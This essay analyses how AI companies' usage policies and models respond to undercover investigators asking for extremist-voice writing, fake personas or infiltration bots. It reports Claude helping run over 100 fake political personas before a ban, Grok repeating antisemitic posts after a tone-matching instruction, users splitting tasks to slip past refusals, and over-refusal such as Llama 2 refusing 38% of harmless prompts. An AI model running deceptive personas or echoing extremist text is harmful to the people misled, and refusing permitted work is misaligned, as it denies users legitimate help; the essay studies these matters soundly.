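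OpenAI's reasoning also fits an undercover post badly. The reporter already has her draft, but the members of the chat haven't read it, and a more fluent version may be more persuasive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a fraud case in which rewording mattered. People posed as hiring managers to cheat job seekers, mostly in Eastern Europe. They wrote in clumsy English and asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to rewrite it as a native speaker would, which made their messages look more professional. Anthropic banned them, though it had not confirmed that they had cheated anyone.

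### Anthropic's rules on false identities

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its products, including people who use Claude through another company's app. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Like OpenAI, Anthropic forbids customers to promote violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. It also forbids them to create or operate fake personas or accounts to mislead people about where the personas or accounts come from, how widely people hold a view, or "whether they are interacting with a human". The policy gives sockpuppets as an example.

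An undercover reporter's account seems to fall within this wording, since it is meant to mislead members about who is behind it. The rule sets no minimum number of accounts, although the reporter could fairly object that the section is about deceptive campaigns and that one person reading a chat isn't running a campaign. Another rule, in the section on disinformation, also covers fake personas, with an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A novelist can use that exception, but a reporter who reveals her false identity in an article six months later has not disclosed it to the people she is talking to.

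Anthropic also forbids customers to get round other platforms' terms, so using an invented name on Facebook could break Facebook's rules and Anthropic's. It requires consumer-facing chatbots, and agents that communicate directly with outsiders, to disclose that they are AI. This requirement rules out an undercover chatbot of the kind used on WhiteDate, even in countries without a law like the EU's AI Act.

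Anthropic mentions journalism only in the surveillance section of its policy. In that section, the company forbids customers to track people's online activities or communications without their consent, but says this doesn't prohibit journalism, or aggregated and anonymised analysis, provided that nobody uses these for the forbidden purposes. A team with a leaked neo-Nazi chat log could rely on this exception to study which ideas spread there, but would have a weaker case for following one named member from forum to forum. The exception applies only to the surveillance section, so it doesn't help a reporter who wants a false account.

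An earlier version of Anthropic's policy also listed automatically published journalistic content as a high-risk use that required extra safeguards, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. The new list does not include publishing.

Anthropic can adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers to fit their public mission and legal powers, if it considers the safeguards adequate. It doesn't say whether any such contract allows fake accounts, but an intelligence service could at least ask for one that does. The policy has no equivalent provision for a newspaper investigating the same group.

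Anthropic also names two programmes through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A security researcher can therefore seek permission for work that would otherwise look like hacking. Anthropic gives these as examples, so others may exist, but it names none for research on extremism. Such a programme would be harder to design because the members of a neo-Nazi chat will never consent to a false account, whereas a company can check that a security tester has the owner's permission to attack a computer system.

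In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic replaced its general ban on lobbying and campaign content with narrower rules against deception and voter targeting, explaining that the ban had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Undercover researchers could argue for a similar change, but they would be asking for permission to deceive people, which Anthropic continued to forbid.

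### Why companies worry about false accounts

The main concern behind these rules is propaganda for hire. In April 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had banned a commercial operator who used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Each account had its own persona with a consistent political position. Claude wrote replies in suitable languages, wrote prompts for image generators, and decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts.

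The operator sold this service to clients in several countries, and the fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seems to have preferred long-term contact to virality. The clients' messages resembled those of state campaigns, although Anthropic had not confirmed a link to any government.

The accounts mainly promoted moderate political views, so a filter for extremist language would have blocked little. They did harm by hiding who was speaking and making a few clients look like many independent citizens. This is the best argument for having rules against deception as well as rules on content.

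More recent cases led Anthropic to gather its scattered rules on deception into one section. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) cites state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Search Engine Journal reports that in one case, an advertising agency based in France ran about 70 sites that posed as independent local news outlets. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and most of the articles attracted few readers.

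Unlike these operators, a reporter with one account wants to learn what a group is doing, has no client whose views she must spread, and will normally reveal the deception when she publishes. But her requests may look much like theirs, since both need a believable biography, a consistent voice and replies that suit the conversation. A propagandist can also call himself a researcher, and a model can't check that claim, just as it couldn't check the Zurich researchers' false claim of consent.

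A newsroom that ran a dozen chatbots to like posts and answer members for months would resemble the banned operator even more closely. It would need much the same software, and Anthropic separately forbids customers to build tools for creating sockpuppet accounts.

### How the rules apply to the six kinds of request

Content rules and deception rules treat some of the six kinds of request very differently. The table applies OpenAI's October 2025 content rules and Anthropic's current deception rules to an investigator who explains that she has a false account in a violent group. Neither company discusses this case, so the entries are interpretations.

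| Kind | OpenAI's content rules | Anthropic's deception rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decoding | Allowed as factual explanation | No obvious conflict |
| 2. Advice on conduct | Mostly allowed | Doubtful if the advice helps to maintain the false account |
| 3. Biography and small talk | Allowed | Forbidden on a plain reading |
| 4. Signals of membership | Forbidden if they praise or endorse the group | Forbidden on a plain reading |
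| 5. Original ideological posts | Forbidden if they support violence or demean a protected group | Forbidden on a plain reading |
| 6. Recruitment or incitement | Forbidden | Forbidden on a plain reading |

Small talk is the clearest example of the difference, because it contains nothing extremist but is meant to make a fake identity believable. A request for a fictional consultant from Leeds, with no other context, gives a model no grounds to refuse, because novelists and drama teachers ask for the same thing.

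OpenAI says its usage policies prohibit spamming and scamming, among other things, but that a model can't easily prevent violations that depend on what people later do with a text. The company handles these mainly through other parts of its system, such as monitoring. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation, intentions or later use of its answer. An investigator may therefore get a sock-puppet biography from a model without difficulty and lose her OpenAI account later, when the company notices how she is using the text.

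### Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, is the most promising for investigators. It forbids customers to facilitate violent extremism, or to deceive people by impersonating someone or presenting AI text as purely human work. But Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This resembles the public-interest test that editors use, but Google decides when to apply it, so a reporter can't assume that her project qualifies.

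Meta's rules for its open-weight Llama models forbid using them to promote terrorism, create false online engagement, or present their output as human-generated. These rules would rule out most undercover chatbots, but Meta can't see what someone does with a copy of Llama on their own computer.

The French company Mistral has released several models under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that doesn't limit what people use the software for. Mistral's online services have separate conditions. The acceptable-use policy xAI published in January 2025 was shorter and more general than its competitors' rules, and mostly required customers to obey the law and avoid harming people.

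### What models do in practice

Published rules are a poor guide to what a model will write. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it said so again when it published its new version in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and a model that gives good answers in training may behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. No training process covers every unusual case, and a request to write as a neo-Nazi in order to expose neo-Nazis is fairly unusual.

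OpenAI has also published a set of test scenarios that uses a small number of examples to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. OpenAI concludes that its models have really improved over time, although part of the measured improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The results are useful for spotting general trends, but a good average across a whole section of the Model Spec doesn't show how a model would handle a vetting question.

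In the influence operation, Claude helped run more than 100 false personas before Anthropic banned the operator. Enforcing the ban on such accounts therefore depended more on Anthropic detecting them than on Claude refusing requests. Claude may have complied because each request looked innocent by itself.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, published an AI Index in January 2026 that scored six models from several companies on how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas. In more than 25,000 chats, its researchers asked the models open questions and whether they agreed with various statements. They also supplied extremist documents and images and asked for talking points in favour of the ideas in them. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and xAI's Grok lowest, with 21.

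An infiltrator might make a request much like the one for talking points, so the large gap between models suggests her choice of model could matter as much as her explanation. But the scores combine very different tasks, so a model could lose points for failing to rebut a false claim as well as for writing a recruitment appeal. The ADL tested models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, and its questions reflect its own view of which statements are antisemitic or extremist.

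In July 2025, Grok's public account on X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In its apology, xAI blamed a change that had been active for about 16 hours. The new instructions included replying like a human and reflecting the tone of the post being answered, which led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts. Anyone building an undercover chatbot would be tempted to give it very similar instructions. In a neo-Nazi chat, a bot that matches the tone of the conversation will write neo-Nazi messages, even if its instructions never mention ideology.

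Models can also be too cautious. For the test set XSTest, Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of them outright, while GPT-4 refused far fewer. These results show that a model can refuse a harmless request because it contains alarming words. They don't show how often a current model would refuse to explain a white-supremacist abbreviation, because the models tested are now old and the prompts were everyday questions.

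Separate filters can cause the same problem. Anthropic's real-time safeguards may block an answer, but the company says a block does not by itself mean the customer has broken the rules. An analyst who pastes in fifty extremist posts for translation might therefore be blocked even though her work is allowed. Cybersecurity researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards, but an extremism analyst would have to rephrase her request, complain to the company or use another model.

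A useful test would give the same models all six kinds of request, with and without a stated research purpose, and have extremism researchers judge the answers. It should count both refusals to decode and recruitment appeals written by the models as failures. The researchers could publish the scores and withhold the worst answers.

### Do refusals only send investigators to open-weight models?

If Claude or ChatGPT refuses, an investigator can download an open-weight model and run it herself. Martha Root's bots ran on such a model, and Yannic Kilcher retrained one on hateful posts. Critics can argue that refusals prevent nothing, because the investigator gets her text anyway, and that the company loses the chance to warn her, limit the text or notice misuse.

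This argument is strong for decoding. Explaining a slogan does little harm, and Llama 3.3 could already define most incel terms when given examples. A refusal only delays the analyst, and it may leave her with a weaker model that misreads a threat. She might still prefer a local model to avoid sending private messages to a company.

The argument is weaker for propaganda. Many reporters lack the equipment or skill to run a large model, and a reporter who has an hour to answer a moderator may write a cautious sentence herself. Those who do switch to an open-weight model may get text that is recognizably AI-written, since Pagan and colleagues could usually detect such models' imitations. Nobody appears to have measured how many investigators switch after a refusal, or what they then post.

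If the argument justified writing an appeal for a reporter, it would also justify writing one for an actual recruiter, who can download the same models. OpenAI accepts a limited version of the argument for translation and spell-checking, where the user already has the text and other tools do the same job. An original appeal to join a violent group is different because it doesn't exist until the model writes it.

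## How should an AI assistant answer such a request?

An AI assistant should explain extremist language to almost anyone who asks, and help investigators plan, stay safe and avoid giving opinions. It should decline to write ideological posts for a live group, even when it believes the person asking, because those posts can harm readers no matter who asked for them.

Suppose the reporter from the first section sends her request an hour before the moderator expects an answer. The assistant sees only a few lines of text. A recruiter who had noticed that models do more for journalists could send the same lines, and so could a teenager who is drawn to the movement and embarrassed to say so. Even if the reporter is honest, the assistant can't know whether the text it writes will go to one moderator or into a thread that newcomers will read for years.

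Asking the user to explain the request wouldn't help much, since a liar can answer as easily as an honest researcher. In its rules on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, they should usually assume good intent.

Context can still make a claim more believable. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, says Claude should be more willing to give sensitive medical information when a business tells Claude it is working with intensive-care teams. Similarly, a reporter's claim could be more plausible if it came through a newspaper's in-house tool. Anthropic adds that people who lie to get help take on part of the responsibility for what follows, though this doesn't protect anyone who reads the post.

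### A thousand people sending the same message

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. They would all get much the same answer, so choosing that answer is more like setting a policy than making a single decision. For example, most people who ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed are curious or want to avoid an accident, and a poisoner could easily find the answer elsewhere, so Claude can give it. Anthropic says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the result.

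Considering the range of people who might send a request works well when the request is to decode extremist language. If a thousand people ask what the same white-supremacist abbreviation means, they will include moderators, teachers, worried parents and analysts. Committed members have little need to ask because they already know.

Ideological posts would do harm even if all thousand people requesting them were honest reporters who used them exactly as they said they would. The reporters would post a thousand arguments for the movement, and members would read them all as sincere. Anthropic's method allows Claude to count that harm, but it is easy to miss when the main question is whom to trust.

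### A formula that counts the readers

A small formula keeps the two sources of harm apart:

expected value = pB − (1 − p)M − R

Here p is the share of askers who are honest, and B is how much the help improves an honest asker's work over what she could have done without it. M is the harm a dishonest asker does by misusing the answer. R is the harm to readers when any asker, honest or not, posts the text.

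The numbers below are invented only to illustrate how the formula behaves. For a decoding request, B is 10, M is 2 and R is 0 because nobody posts the explanation. For an ideological post, B is 5, M is 20 and R is 8.

| Share of honest askers (p) | Decoding request | Ideological post |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | −3 |
| 90% | 8.8 | −5.5 |
| 50% | 4 | −15.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | −25.5 |

Rearranging the formula shows that helping is worthwhile when p, the share of honest askers, is greater than (M + R) ÷ (B + M). For decoding, that is 2 ÷ 12, so the assistant should answer if more than about one asker in six is honest. For the post, it is 28 ÷ 25, which is more than 1, so writing it wouldn't be worthwhile even if every asker were honest.

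The result for the post therefore holds for any value of p, as long as R is larger than B. Suppose a post would get the reporter into a chat where members were planning an attack, and B rose from 5 to 10. Writing it would then be worthwhile if more than about 93% of askers were honest. Someone who thinks one more post in a hateful chat does almost no harm could leave B at 5 and lower R to 1, and the threshold would then be 84%.

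Nobody has measured R, but it is probably tiny for a vague remark and much larger for a persuasive essay that lonely teenagers will read. B is uncertain too, but Alexander Nabert's team and the reporter on WhiteDate got their material largely without writing ideology, so an ideological post probably adds little to most investigations.

The share of honest askers, p, can also change in response to the assistant's policy. In an example from OpenAI, a father of two daughters asks a model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments but not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Similarly, if saying "I'm a journalist" were enough to get a neo-Nazi essay, recruiters would soon learn to say it, and p would fall.

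### Judging the answer instead of the asker

Since an assistant can't measure p, it can pay more attention to what its answer would do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. Older models learned to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, the earlier model o3 gave exact figures for igniting a firework material from a distance when the request sounded technical, but refused to give them when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

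The newer method multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. A clearly unsafe answer scores zero, however helpful it is, while a refusal can still score high if it offers a useful alternative. OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and found that it made answers to ambiguous requests safer and the remaining failures less severe.

This approach would stop people from getting a recruitment appeal by telling a good cover story, but a polite paragraph against an asylum hostel could be worded the same way for a novel or a live chat. If the reporter says it is for a chat, the assistant should decline. Awkwardly, she then gets less by being honest than she would by claiming to write fiction. The assistant can reduce this problem by giving honest investigators help that a novelist wouldn't need, such as a safety plan.

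Making a dangerous answer vaguer doesn't necessarily make it safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. When models answered ambiguous requests with only general information, their answers were still often unsafe, because they could reveal how something worked or where its weak points were. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and did that task in detail.

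The models chose which requests to turn into something safer, so those requests may already have been easier, and another AI model judged the answers. But the finding makes sense for undercover work, because an outline of a persuasive post, with the arguments in order, is already most of the post. Helping the reporter avoid giving her opinion is a different task, and the assistant can do it properly.

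### How much should it write?

The strictest policy is to refuse all writing in an extremist voice. Its supporters can argue that it is predictable, that it is hard to talk a model out of, and that nobody has to judge a stranger's honesty. A reporter would know before she went undercover that she would have to write such messages herself. But the policy rules out even a two-word agreement sent privately to a man who has run an extremist group for years, which would harm almost nobody. It could also push the reporter towards an open-weight model that will write anything she asks for. Applied too literally, it would stop a model from helping a novelist write a villain's dialogue.

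A more permissive policy allows short signals of membership but no arguments. With invented values of 5 for B, 1 for M and 1 for R, a signal is worth writing if more than a third of askers are honest. But moderators ask follow-up questions. Anthropic warns that users may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and an honest reporter could do this by accident by asking for help with each new question. To prevent this, the assistant would have to exclude reasons, conversion stories and claims about the group's targets, not just limit length.

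Others would let an assistant write anything an investigation needs once a company has verified the investigator. An ethics committee or an experienced editor has far more information about a project than a model has, and can weigh an unusual benefit such as preventing an attack. A verified investigator could lose her job and reputation if she misuses the text. This is the best argument for writing ideology, because it deals with people who lie about their purpose and allows for the rare case where B is very large.

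### What verification could check

A company could ask an academic for her ethics approval and confirm it with the university, and it could check a journalist's request by contacting a named editor through the newspaper's published details. It could also ask either of them which group she is studying, what the most extreme message is that her committee or editor has approved, who will read the drafts and when the project ends. Anthropic's verification programmes for other fields could serve as a model.

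In the formula, verification raises p and probably lowers M, but it does little to reduce R, because a verified reporter's essay reads just like an unverified one's. Her committee could reduce R by allowing only private replies to a moderator, but then she would have little use for an essay.

Verification would also exclude many of the people who do this work. A freelancer may have no editor to vouch for her until she sells the story. Activists such as Martha Root have no ethics committee, and some academics infiltrate groups as private citizens because their universities approve only lurking. A researcher under a hostile government might have to reveal her project to a university that would report her, while that government's security service could pass verification by giving its officers convincing documents.

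The company would also hold a list of undercover investigators, which extremists and governments would want to steal. It could reduce this risk by deleting a freelancer's documents after checking them, or by letting a press-freedom organisation vouch for her without giving her name, but someone would still have to know who she was.

Verified access would help more with reading extremist material than with writing it. If a safety filter keeps blocking an analyst who needs to translate fifty extremist posts, a company could check who she is and relax the filter. Nobody in the chat would see the translations, so R would stay at zero. In the rare investigation that needs a sentence of ideology, the reporter and her editor can write it themselves, since they know the chat and will have to defend the decision.

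The five responses below therefore include non-committal replies but no statements of extremist belief. Someone who favours the more permissive policy would add a brief signal of agreement in the vetting case.

### Explaining a coded phrase

When an analyst pastes in a post containing a number code and asks what it means, the assistant explains the code, where it came from, whom it targets and whether it also has innocent uses. It says how sure it is and that the meaning may have changed since its training data ended. If it is unsure, it asks for surrounding posts, since models decode such terms better with examples. If the post looks like a threat, the assistant says so and suggests contacting the police.

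The assistant has no reason to refuse, so it explains plainly what the code means, without asking why she wants to know or adding a warning about hate speech. Anthropic lists needless caveats and unfounded suspicion among the faults it wants Claude to avoid. The same explanation would be a good answer for a teenager who had come across the code and was curious about the movement.

The analyst might then ask for a list of current phrases that would make her own account convincing. The assistant declines because this is a request for help with writing. It could say, "I'd rather not put together a list for posting, but if you send me anything you don't understand, I'll explain it."

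### Preparing for vetting

A reporter who has an interview with a moderator tomorrow asks the assistant for answers that he will accept. The assistant begins with her safety. It helps her decide which personal details she will never give, who will know when the interview starts and ends, and what she will do if the moderator demands that she show identification, meet him or commit a crime. It also suggests that she and her editor agree on when she will leave.

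It can then play a suspicious interviewer, asking questions in neutral language and pressing her when she hesitates. After each answer, it tells her whether she has stated a belief or made a claim that someone could repeat. It also helps her prepare non-committal replies, such as saying that she is new and wants to read first, declining to discuss something personal, or asking the moderator what he thinks. The assistant should warn her that these replies may fail and that the group may turn her away.

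The assistant won't write a statement of belief for the user or a story about how she came to hold it. It could tell her, "I can help you get through the interview without arguing for their ideology. I won't write the argument, because other members might read it and believe it." She then knows what to expect and still has time to prepare.

Non-committal replies contain no praise for the group, so they appear to fit OpenAI's content rules. Anthropic's ban on fake personas is broader and seems to cover any help with keeping up the false account, including the rehearsal. Under a strict reading, Claude could discuss her safety, the law and whether she needs to go undercover, but would have to leave the interview to her and her editor.

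### Reviewing a reporter's own draft

Another reporter has written 120 words for a moderator and asks whether they are all right. The assistant marks each sentence that states a belief, gives a reason another member could reuse, names a target, risks breaking the law or reveals something about her real life. It then suggests what to cut, which may leave only two harmless sentences.

If she was going to post the draft anyway, the cuts reduce the harm. The formula attributes all of R to the assistant's help, but in this case only the difference between her draft and the edited version matters. Editing could also make the post more harmful, since removing a clumsy sentence may make the remaining argument more persuasive. So the assistant should remove whole arguments and leave the style of the rest alone.

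The assistant declines to add slang, strengthen the reasoning or make her sound more committed. It must also tell her so, because Anthropic doesn't want Claude to deliberately give a weaker answer while implying that it has done its best. Anthropic wants Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector", which can decline part of a task without giving all its reasons but must not hide that it is declining. The assistant might write, "I've only marked what I would remove. I haven't tried to make the rest more convincing."

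Marking up a draft is closer to analysis than to writing propaganda, so OpenAI's rules probably permit it, even if their allowance for polishing a user's own text doesn't cover extremism. Anthropic's rule on false accounts could still be an obstacle if she has said where the text will go.

### Writing a week of posts

A researcher asks for fourteen posts, two a day, in which a committed member of an extremist group comments on the news. She says she has ethics approval and wants to see how the group responds. The assistant declines to write any of the posts. It doesn't offer a milder set or an outline either, because members would still read the resulting posts as sincere.

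The plan also has a practical flaw. Posts written a week in advance don't reply to anyone, so they would mostly start discussions, and she would end up studying reactions to her own propaganda. If she wants to know how members respond to news, she can collect what they write when it breaks. The assistant can help her choose events, design categories for the responses, and keep a record that separates her own messages from everyone else's.

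It can also help her return to her ethics committee with a more precise application by drafting her reasons for posting at all and describing the kinds of message she would send, without writing examples.

A refusal shouldn't suggest that she is lying, since she may well have the approval she mentions. The assistant could say, "I won't write posts for a live group, even for approved research, because the members would take them as real. What are you hoping to find out?" The question doesn't conflict with OpenAI's rule against asking about intent, because the assistant has already declined to write the posts and is asking only to find a better way to help. Both companies' rules would also forbid most such posts.

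### Running a bot

If a newsroom asked the assistant to run an account in a neo-Nazi channel for a month, chatting with members and saving what they say, the assistant itself would be deceiving people. Anthropic generally considers harm that Claude causes directly worse than harm that someone else causes with its help, just as it is worse for a locksmith to break into a house than to teach a lockpicking class to a burglar. Anthropic also wants Claude, by default, never to make people think they are talking to a human.

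The assistant declines to run the account, write the bot's instructions or build the software that would send its messages. A slur filter wouldn't change this, because polite encouragement would still get through. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids the project, which may be illegal in the EU.

The assistant can offer to build a tool that reads the channel but doesn't post in it. If the newsroom may lawfully collect the channel's messages, the tool could translate them, group them by subject, and alert a journalist when someone seems to be a child or to be planning an attack. The tool shouldn't compile files on named members, which would probably break Anthropic's surveillance rules. The assistant might say, "I can build a tool that reads the channel and leaves any writing to your staff, but I can't pose as a member or build something that does."

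The newsroom may reply that it will use an open-weight model instead. The assistant still declines to build the bot, but it can urge the editors to talk to a lawyer first and to have a person read every message before it is sent.
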